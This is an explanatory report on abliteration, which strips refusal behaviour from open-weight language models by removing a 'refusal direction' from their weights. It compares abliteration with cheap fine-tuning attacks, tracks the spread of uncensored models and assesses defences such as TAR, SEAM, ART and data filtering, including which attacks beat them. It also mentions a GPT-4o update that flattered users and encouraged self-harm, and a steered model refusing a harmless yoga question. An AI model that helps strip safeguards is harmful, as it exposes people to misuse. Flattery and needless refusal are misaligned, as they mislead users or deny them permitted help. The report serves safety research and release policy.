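# Abliteration and the robustness of safeguards in open-weight AI models: what it means for release policy

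## What is abliteration, and what did the refusal-direction study show?

Abliteration removes most of a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by editing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. It requires no retraining. The name blends "ablation" and "obliteration", according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy. The technique is based on a 2024 finding that refusal in many chat models depends on one direction in their internal activations. It matters for policy because anyone who can download a model's weights can attempt it.

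### Open weights, closed models and the habit of refusing

A closed model stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the provider can see what they do with it and can change or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known open-weight families, and most of the experiments below used them.

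Both kinds of model usually refuse some requests, which they learn to do late in training. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a large collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights towards the answers they prefer. Refusal first appeared as a side effect of that method, according to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Developers now train for it on purpose, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, lists two other methods that produce it: preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and constitutional training, in which written principles guide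 the feedback. All of these methods produce a built-in safeguard, which is stored in the weights and distributed with them.

Providers of closed models add external safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. These safeguards are not part of the weights. A filter, for example, is a separate program, so a person who runs the weights on their own machine can leave it out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think filters are well worth publishing with open weights but call them trivial for users to disable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published when the company released open weights in August 2025, acknowledged that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that OpenAI would then have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

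For the same reason, developers cannot recall an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to the closed GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

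Some open models have little built-in refusal. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For these tasks, there was no refusal in the weights to remove. Z.ai can add protections to its own hosted service, but they don't apply when a user runs the weights elsewhere.

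### The refusal direction

As a chat model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers had already found that some directions in this space correspond to features of the text, such as its language or sentiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The difference is an arrow pointing from "harmless" to "harmful", and scaling it to length one gives the refusal direction, r.

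A difference between averages shows only a correlation. To find out whether r has any effect on behaviour, Arditi and colleagues removed it from the activations while the model was running:

x' = x − r rᵀx

Here x is an activation, and rᵀx is a number that measures how far x points along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r. The formula subtracts that part from x, leaving the rest unchanged.

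For example, in three dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and x = (2, 1, 5). Then rᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2, so the part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from x gives x' = (0.8, −0.6, 5). This has no component along r, since rᵀx' = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0 × 5 = 0. The third component of x is still 5 because the third component of r is zero.

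With the refusal direction r removed, the models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding r to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse those too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. Together, these results show that r is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is what "mediated" means in the paper's title.

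Abliteration makes the same removal permanent with an equivalent edit to the weights, which stops the model from writing anything along r.

### What Arditi and colleagues measured

The study covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Some had learned to refuse from examples and others through preference training, and the result held for both groups.

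Arditi and colleagues compared abliteration with other attacks using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on which a classifier judges whether the model complied. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of requests with which the model complied, for the six models in that comparison. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message.

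| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Abliterated, default system prompt | Abliterated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On Qwen 7B, the edit did as well as an attack that searches for a new string of characters to defeat each request (79.5%). With its default system prompt, however, the edited Llama-2 70B still complied with fewer than one request in twenty. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording does not explain the whole gap. The last column is the relevant one for open weights, since whoever runs the model decides whether to use a system prompt. Even there, the classifier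 counted no success for between a fifth and two fifths of the requests.

The edit cost under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and did little damage that ordinary tests could detect. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 79.9 before the edit. Its scores on science questions and school mathematics fell by less than half a point. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was the exception. Llama-3 70B lost 2.3 points on it, and the largest model in each of the other four families lost between 1.0 and 3.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so some change is unsurprising.

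Work on newer models has mostly reproduced this pattern. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with the refusal direction removed. Five of the scores changed by 0.7 points or less, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7 to 72.6. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a legitimate use in criminal courts, which need models that will translate and summarise disturbing material. Ordinary chat models sometimes refuse or tone it down. Abliteration cut the share of toned-down summaries from 12.3% to 3.7% and barely reduced translation quality. It also raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 14.5% to 55.5% and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, a larger drop than Arditi and colleagues listed for any of the largest models in their five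 families.

### Three limits of the study

All 13 models are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warned that the finding might not apply to larger models or to the best closed ones. There is still little evidence from the largest models. CTC at West Point describes abliteration at that scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance, but cites a July 2026 experiment that carried out targeted removal of refusals on Kimi K2, an open model with one trillion parameters. Size alone therefore does not prevent abliteration, but one experiment cannot show how well it works on large models in general.

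General benchmarks can also miss side effects, because they measure ability and an edit may change inclination instead. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for this by having models predict whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall over the coming week, a task that no model refuses. A recent Gemma model and a recent Qwen model each made 5,400 predictions in original form and 5,400 in abliterated form, using identical evidence. The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence dropped very slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. No version showed any forecasting skill. The increase in optimism is the firmest of these results, because Fafuła had registered that prediction in advance. However, a single third party produced both abliterated models,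 so the shift could be partly due to that party's version of the edit.

Another side effect, which MMLU scores would not have predicted, looks like an improvement. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and check whether the model detects it. Weakening the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, with each model's largest gain between 14.6 and 58.2 points. Weakening a random direction mostly had no effect.

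Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does and allowed that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

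Reblitz-Richardson found a related separation between moral representation and refusal in OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes snapshots from the whole training run. The model's representation of moral content formed before any safety training. The refusal direction mostly formed later and only faintly resembled anything in the earlier model. Removing it cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero but barely changed moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). An abliterated model can therefore still represent a request as wrong and answer it anyway. This varies by model family, and in Llama refusal seems to draw more broadly on moral content.

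### One direction or many?

The "single direction" of the title has not held up well as a description. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference between averages, and they found cones of them in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular ones in non-negative amounts. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies in the cone built from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The cones had up to five dimensions, and any direction inside one could switch refusal off or on, though less dependably as the number of dimensions grew.

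In the toy example, x' still has a component of 0.8 along (1, 0, 0). If that direction also controls refusal, removing r alone should leave some refusal behind, which makes the original result puzzling. Part of the explanation is probably that perpendicular directions can still affect each other inside a real network. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction and found that a perpendicular one weakened in later layers. They then applied a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either left the other as strong as before at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each additional direction was less effective alone, but in a small Gemma model, removing four or more together worked better than the original method. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. The researchers add that they optimised every direction towards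 the same target answers, so they may have missed others.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. They used models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together, to above 90% in Gemma, and the responses differed mainly in wording, with one direction producing an apology for not being human and another a legal disclaimer. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. They attribute it to a core of internal features that all the categories share,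 with more specialised features giving each category its style.

Removing a direction had less uniform effects. On a pool of refused requests from all categories, removing a direction computed from one category usually turned only a minority of refusals into answers, and never more than 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories turned 87.1% into answers in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama-3 and 81.1% in Gemma. Some of the single-category figures are hard to interpret. Removing the main safety direction turned just 1.8% of refusals into answers in Gemma, although Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, as Arditi and colleagues had found. The pool includes many requests unrelated to safety, but that does not seem enough to explain the difference.

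These findings change the scientific description of refusal considerably, but they barely affect the policy conclusion. That conclusion holds however many directions there are, because it requires only that someone who has the weights can remove most refusals cheaply and keep a capable model. Removing the single mixed direction of Joad and colleagues disabled most refusals of every kind. A fuller understanding of refusal has so far made removal more precise. Removing the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than removing the original direction.

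The dispute affects how to interpret a test of a safeguard. Suppose a developer removes one crudely chosen direction, sees that the model still refuses, and concludes that the safeguard is robust. The results from Joad and colleagues suggest that a better-chosen direction might have removed most of those refusals, and that some of the rest may have occurred only because the model lacked the ability or information to answer.

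## How does abliteration compare with removing safeguards by fine-tuning?

Before abliteration, people removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar answers. A fine-tuning attack works the same way as ordinary fine-tuning, such as a company adapting a model for customer support, except that the examples show the model complying with harmful requests.

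Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

and training changes only the matrices B and A. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so that it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The product BA is called an adapter, and anyone who has the original model can add it. Abliteration also makes a low-rank change to the weights, in fact a change of rank one, the lowest possible. The difference is that the person making the edit calculates the change from the refusal direction and trains nothing.

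### The attacks of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked an open-weight model, Llama-2 7B, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the main measure was the share of answers that scored 5.

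Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of harmful responses to test requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2 7B, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so both models had generalised from a few examples to many kinds of harmful request.

OpenAI screened the training data that customers uploaded, but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in their largest attack. A stricter screen could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and GPT-4 flagged none of them. Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of maximally harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

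Customers could also weaken the safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, the share rose from about 5% to 31.8% with one collection and 23.9% with the other. For Llama-2 7B it rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%.

A closed model whose provider offers fine-tuning was therefore exposed to the same attack as an open one. But the provider can still respond by improving its screening, withdrawing the service, or mixing examples of refusal into the data customers upload. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Nobody can impose such measures on a person who trains downloaded weights on their own machine.

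*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), from the same autumn, describes an attack on what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. The attack used LoRA on a single graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. Lermen and colleagues also asked 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from their training examples, and the refusal rate over the whole set was only 1.9%. General ability did not suffer. The model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

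*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping group, reports a similar attack on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, also for under $200 but without LoRA or any similar shortcut. Refusals on a standard set of 520 harmful instructions fell from 99.0% to 2.1%, and the altered model scored slightly lower than the original on most of eight capability tests. Because a model can stop refusing and still not give users what they asked for, Gade and colleagues also had a person rate how useful the answers were. The average rating was between "moderately" and "very" helpful.

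Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the original 13B model cost Meta about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what they spent altering it. Meta had also hired over 350 people for just one stage of its safety training. The researchers withheld the altered weights, the training data and the method, but other developers had already published models without guardrails, including versions of Llama 2 and Falcon.

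### The two methods side by side

By mid-2024, fine-tuning attacks had become much cheaper. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, used standard fine-tuning on one GPU to remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost under $0.50. These figures cover only computing, since Volkov reused training examples from the two earlier projects. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent included making their examples, so comparing it with $2.50 overstates how much the cost fell.

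Arditi and colleagues had published their refusal-direction study a few weeks earlier. Their paper and Volkov's each compare abliteration with fine-tuning on the same model, using the same tests. The table takes its figures for refusals and harmful answers from Arditi and colleagues, and its capability scores from Volkov, who used shortened versions of the usual tests.

| | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Abliteration |
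|---|---|---|
| Training needed | Yes, about 45 minutes for a 70B model | None, but finding the direction takes about an hour for the largest models |
| Harmful examples needed | Harmful requests with harmful answers | Harmful requests only, plus harmless ones for contrast |
| Computing cost, 70B model | Under $2.50 | Under $5 |
| Refusals, Llama 3 8B (95% before) | 0% | 1% |
| Answers judged harmful, Llama 3 8B (3% before) | 92% | 85% |
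| General knowledge (MMLU), Llama 3 70B (72.3 before) | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B (91.6 before) | 87.0 | 92.5 |

Both methods removed nearly all refusals. Fine-tuning produced somewhat more harmful answers in the smaller model, which is unsurprising because it trains the model on examples of harmful answers, whereas abliteration only stops the model from refusing. Volkov's results for Llama 3 70B on HarmBench are mixed. The fine-tuned version complied with 100% of the harassment requests and the abliterated one with 80%, but the abliterated version complied slightly more often with requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs (100% against 96.4%) and misinformation (96.9% against 93.9%). Each category contains only a few dozen requests, so a few different answers would change the order.

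Neither method helped much with requests to reproduce copyrighted text. HarmBench counts only accurate reproduction as success, and removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it lacks. The unaltered Llama 3 70B succeeded on 33% of these requests, the fine-tuned version on 32% and the abliterated version on 38%.

Abliteration seems to affect the rest of the model slightly less than fine-tuning does. In Volkov's tests, fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's mathematics score by 4.6 points and Llama 3 8B's by 8.3 points. Abliteration left the larger model's score about the same and lowered the smaller one's by 4.5 points. Arditi and colleagues also measured how well each altered version of Llama 3 8B predicted the original's answers to harmless requests. The prediction error was 0.195 for the original, 0.213 after abliteration and 0.273 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a different set of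 examples might narrow the gap.

Abliteration was therefore neither cheaper nor clearly more effective than fine-tuning when it appeared. It was new in that it needed no training and no harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison model on 243 pairs of harmful requests and answers. The training took ten minutes, but they write that assembling a good set of pairs took real effort.

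Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning teaches a model from examples, so an attacker could use it to make the model better at a harmful task as well as more willing to attempt it. Gade and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve performance considerably in areas such as deception and harassment, but they did not test this.

### Did abliteration make open release riskier?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made safeguards marginally easier to remove, but argued that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. This was a reasonable view of what a competent attacker could do in 2024, when anyone who knew how to fine-tune a model could already remove its refusals for a few dollars. The year before, it cost under $200. Obtaining harmful answers to train on was not much of an obstacle either. Ten examples were enough to do serious damage in the experiments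 by Qi and colleagues, and the copyright questions used by Lermen and colleagues suggest that the examples need not cover the subject an attacker cares about. Volkov's reuse of old examples on a new model shows that someone has to assemble them only once.

People who could not fine-tune a model themselves could download one that someone else had altered. Gade and colleagues tested the altered version of Llama 2 13B that ranked highest on a public leaderboard and found that it refused only 13.3% of the 520 harmful instructions. It hardly matters to the person downloading such a model how its maker removed the refusals. LoRA makes distribution simpler still, because the maker can publish just the adapter, which in Volkov's case was under 100 megabytes.

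The claim is less convincing for the number of people who make altered models. Abliteration is easier to automate, because the user does not have to collect harmful answers or check that training has gone well. Volkov notes that a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without safeguards appeared in 2024, 20 days after Meta released the original, and its maker had used abliteration. A skilled person could probably have produced it by fine-tuning in the same time, so the example is better evidence of which method people preferred than of what had become possible.

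Arditi and colleagues also based their judgement on the models of the time. They thought the risk of misuse from those models might be relatively low but warned that it could soon become significant. Removing a model's refusals can only expose abilities it already has, so each more capable open release makes both methods more dangerous, even if neither gets cheaper.

### What had changed by 2026

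By 2026, software could carry out the whole procedure. The law firm Akerman describes a test in which a Financial Times journalist used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered requests that the original had refused. According to the tool's creator, people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which together have 13 million downloads.

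Counts from the main platform for sharing open models show similar growth. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that the platform listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models altered by other methods. In July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That count includes labels other than "abliterated", so comparing it with the May figure does not measure growth. In 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories on the platform and identified a growing population of altered models.

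These figures don't show how many people use altered models, because the same model can appear several times in different sizes and file formats, and one person can download it repeatedly. They don't measure harm either, since many users have legitimate reasons, like the courts that need faithful translations of disturbing evidence. Open models also became more numerous and more capable over the same period, which would have increased the number of altered versions under any method. Still, a tenfold rise in two years, with abliteration overtaking the alternatives, is hard to explain unless the method's convenience contributed. On this evidence, abliteration changed the risk profile by making removal a routine step that people without much expertise could take, although the download figures don't show how much additional misuse has followed.

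Altered models comply with most requests. In a pilot test reported by CTC at West Point, researchers gave terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two publicly available versions with their safeguards removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. The researchers used single, simple prompts and did not try to argue a model out of a refusal, so the test probably understates how much help a persistent user could get from the unaltered models.

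### Large models and commercial hosting

The largest open models need far more computing power than most individuals own, whether or not they have safeguards. CTC at West Point gives the example of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. CTC calls the model's size a logistical barrier, which disappears once someone with enough hardware offers an altered version as an online service.

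At least one company already sells access to an open-weight model without many of its usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that offers a version of GLM-5.3, a recent model from Z.ai. Customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. The company argues that security teams need a model that will imitate attackers so that they can test their defences quickly. Critics quoted in the coverage worry about misuse. Gizmodo describes the company's models as trained to handle requests that other systems decline, so the company may have used further training, either alongside abliteration or instead of it.

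Hosting removes the need for hardware and technical skill, but it puts a company between the user and the model again. The host can choose to apply the same external safeguards as the provider of a closed model.

Apart from the Kimi K2 experiment, there is little public evidence of how well abliteration works on models of this size. When CTC at West Point published its article, nobody outside Moonshot AI could say how well Kimi K3's safeguards would hold up.

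### Do side effects limit the risk?

If removing safeguards badly damaged a model, altered versions would be less useful to attackers and everyone else. For small and medium-sized models, the measured damage is mostly slight, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in school mathematics when Arditi and colleagues abliterated it. TruthfulQA scores also drop after abliteration, but Arditi and colleagues point out that earlier researchers saw the same drop after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. This suggests that the loss of refusals causes the drop, whichever method is used to remove them.

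The shift towards optimism in Fafuła's share-price experiment is better evidence of unintended change. But the experiment included no fine-tuned versions, so it does not show whether fine-tuning would have caused a smaller or larger shift.

These side effects matter most to legitimate users, such as courts or security teams, who rely on an altered model's judgement across many tasks and should test for shifts that standard benchmarks miss. An attacker who wants answers to a few requests can tolerate a model that is slightly more optimistic or a few points worse at mathematics. If abliteration seriously damaged the largest models, that would hinder attackers more, but only if fine-tuning failed on those models too, because attackers still have the original weights and can train the refusals away instead.

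## What can a developer do before releasing weights?

A developer cannot patch or recall open weights, so any lasting protection has to be built into the model before release. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. They have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals exposes less. A developer can also remove the refusals from its own model, measure what the result can do, and use those measurements to decide whether to release the weights.

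### Making refusals harder to remove

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic goal is to make tampering so laborious that fewer people manage it. Two prominent defences, TAR and SEAM, are meant to make fine-tuning attacks harder in this way.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) rehearses the attack. At each training step the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the current model and checks whether the attacked version still prefers refusing to complying. Training then adjusts the original weights to strengthen that preference. Let θ stand for the weights and L for a score that rises as a model comes to prefer harmful answers. Ordinary safety training lowers L(θ), whereas TAR lowers the average, over many simulated attacks, of

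L(attack(θ))

A further term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was.

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It does this by training the model so that its gradients on harmful and ordinary examples point in opposing directions. The gradient of a model's error on a set of examples is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For example, if a model has only two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and an ordinary gradient of (−0.8, 0.6), a small step of harmful training might change the weights by (−0.1, 0). The error on harmful examples then falls by about 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while the error on ordinary examples rises by about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the attacker loses general ability almost as fast as they gain compliance.

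Both defences are designed for attackers who train the model. Abliteration involves no training, so it never triggers SEAM's penalty, and TAR's rehearsals did not include it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the consequences on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and each model's MMLU score before any attack.

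| Defence | No attack | Abliteration, any of 96 variants | Abliteration, one variant chosen beforehand | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary training | 13 | 85 | not reported | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 58 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 6 | 47.4 |

In the 85%, 73% and 26% figures, a request counts as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer. That suits an attacker who can try every variant, but it overstates how often a single altered model would give harmful answers to the people who download it. Even so, one well-chosen variant defeated SEAM on more than half of the requests. Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Prefilling alone raised none of this model's success rates by more than nine percentage points.

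TAR's 26% is less reassuring than it looks. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in another experiment in the same paper. That experiment also used BeaverTails requests and the same model, but a different classifier judged the answers. For TAR on HarmBench, the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another for what should be the same attack. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 20 points. A model that has lost that much ability will probably answer harmful requests worse too, so some of the apparent resistance may be incompetence. Few developers would release a model that had become so much less capable.

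### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose another defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. ART repeatedly abliterates the current model and then changes the original weights so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful text.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% under the stricter judge, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rates to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%. Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept ART's training light, so a heavier version might do better. Against the current version, an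 attacker would still succeed on about half of the requests or more.

In 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues tried a different method, called extended refusal. They trained models to explain at length why a request is harmful before declining it, instead of opening with a stock apology. Spreading the refusal over many words makes it harder to remove by suppressing one direction, and their small models still refused most harmful requests after abliteration. Kuo and colleagues did not include extended refusal in their comparison. Like ART, extended refusal leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place, and an attacker who fails with abliteration can try fine-tuning instead.

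### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with documents related to biological threats filtered out. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword check. The strictest filter discarded all the documents that the check flagged. A milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training, and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

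O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted far better than models protected by other means. Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They could also fail by accident. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

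O'Brien and colleagues did not test abliteration, because their models had not been trained to follow instructions and so had not learned to refuse requests. The way abliteration works suggests that filtering training data should still be effective against it, because removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge.

The researchers themselves say that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Suitable text is harder to get. The biology benchmark and its accompanying documents are part of a set that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore protects a model mainly when the knowledge it removes is hard to find elsewhere.

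Filtering also has gaps that more care cannot close. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. A search tool could supply such passages. Circuit breaking blocked this in the unmodified models, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the document could simply read it, which limits how much the model adds, though a novice may still need help understanding the document.

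Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were not reliably more resistant to attack, and were less resistant in some tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can develop a tendency such as toxicity from almost any training data. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning about a pathogen but not from writing a threatening letter.

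The result comes from small models and a single subject, and it depends on how thoroughly the developer filters. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving leaves every important fact somewhere in the collection, so this is weak evidence against removing a subject completely. Outsiders have had trouble comparing companies' filtering. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

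### Why hacking skill is hard to filter

The largest public attempt to apply the idea to hacking is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

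The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They may have removed so little partly because they came late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the cuts could not have removed anything K3 had already learned. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training.

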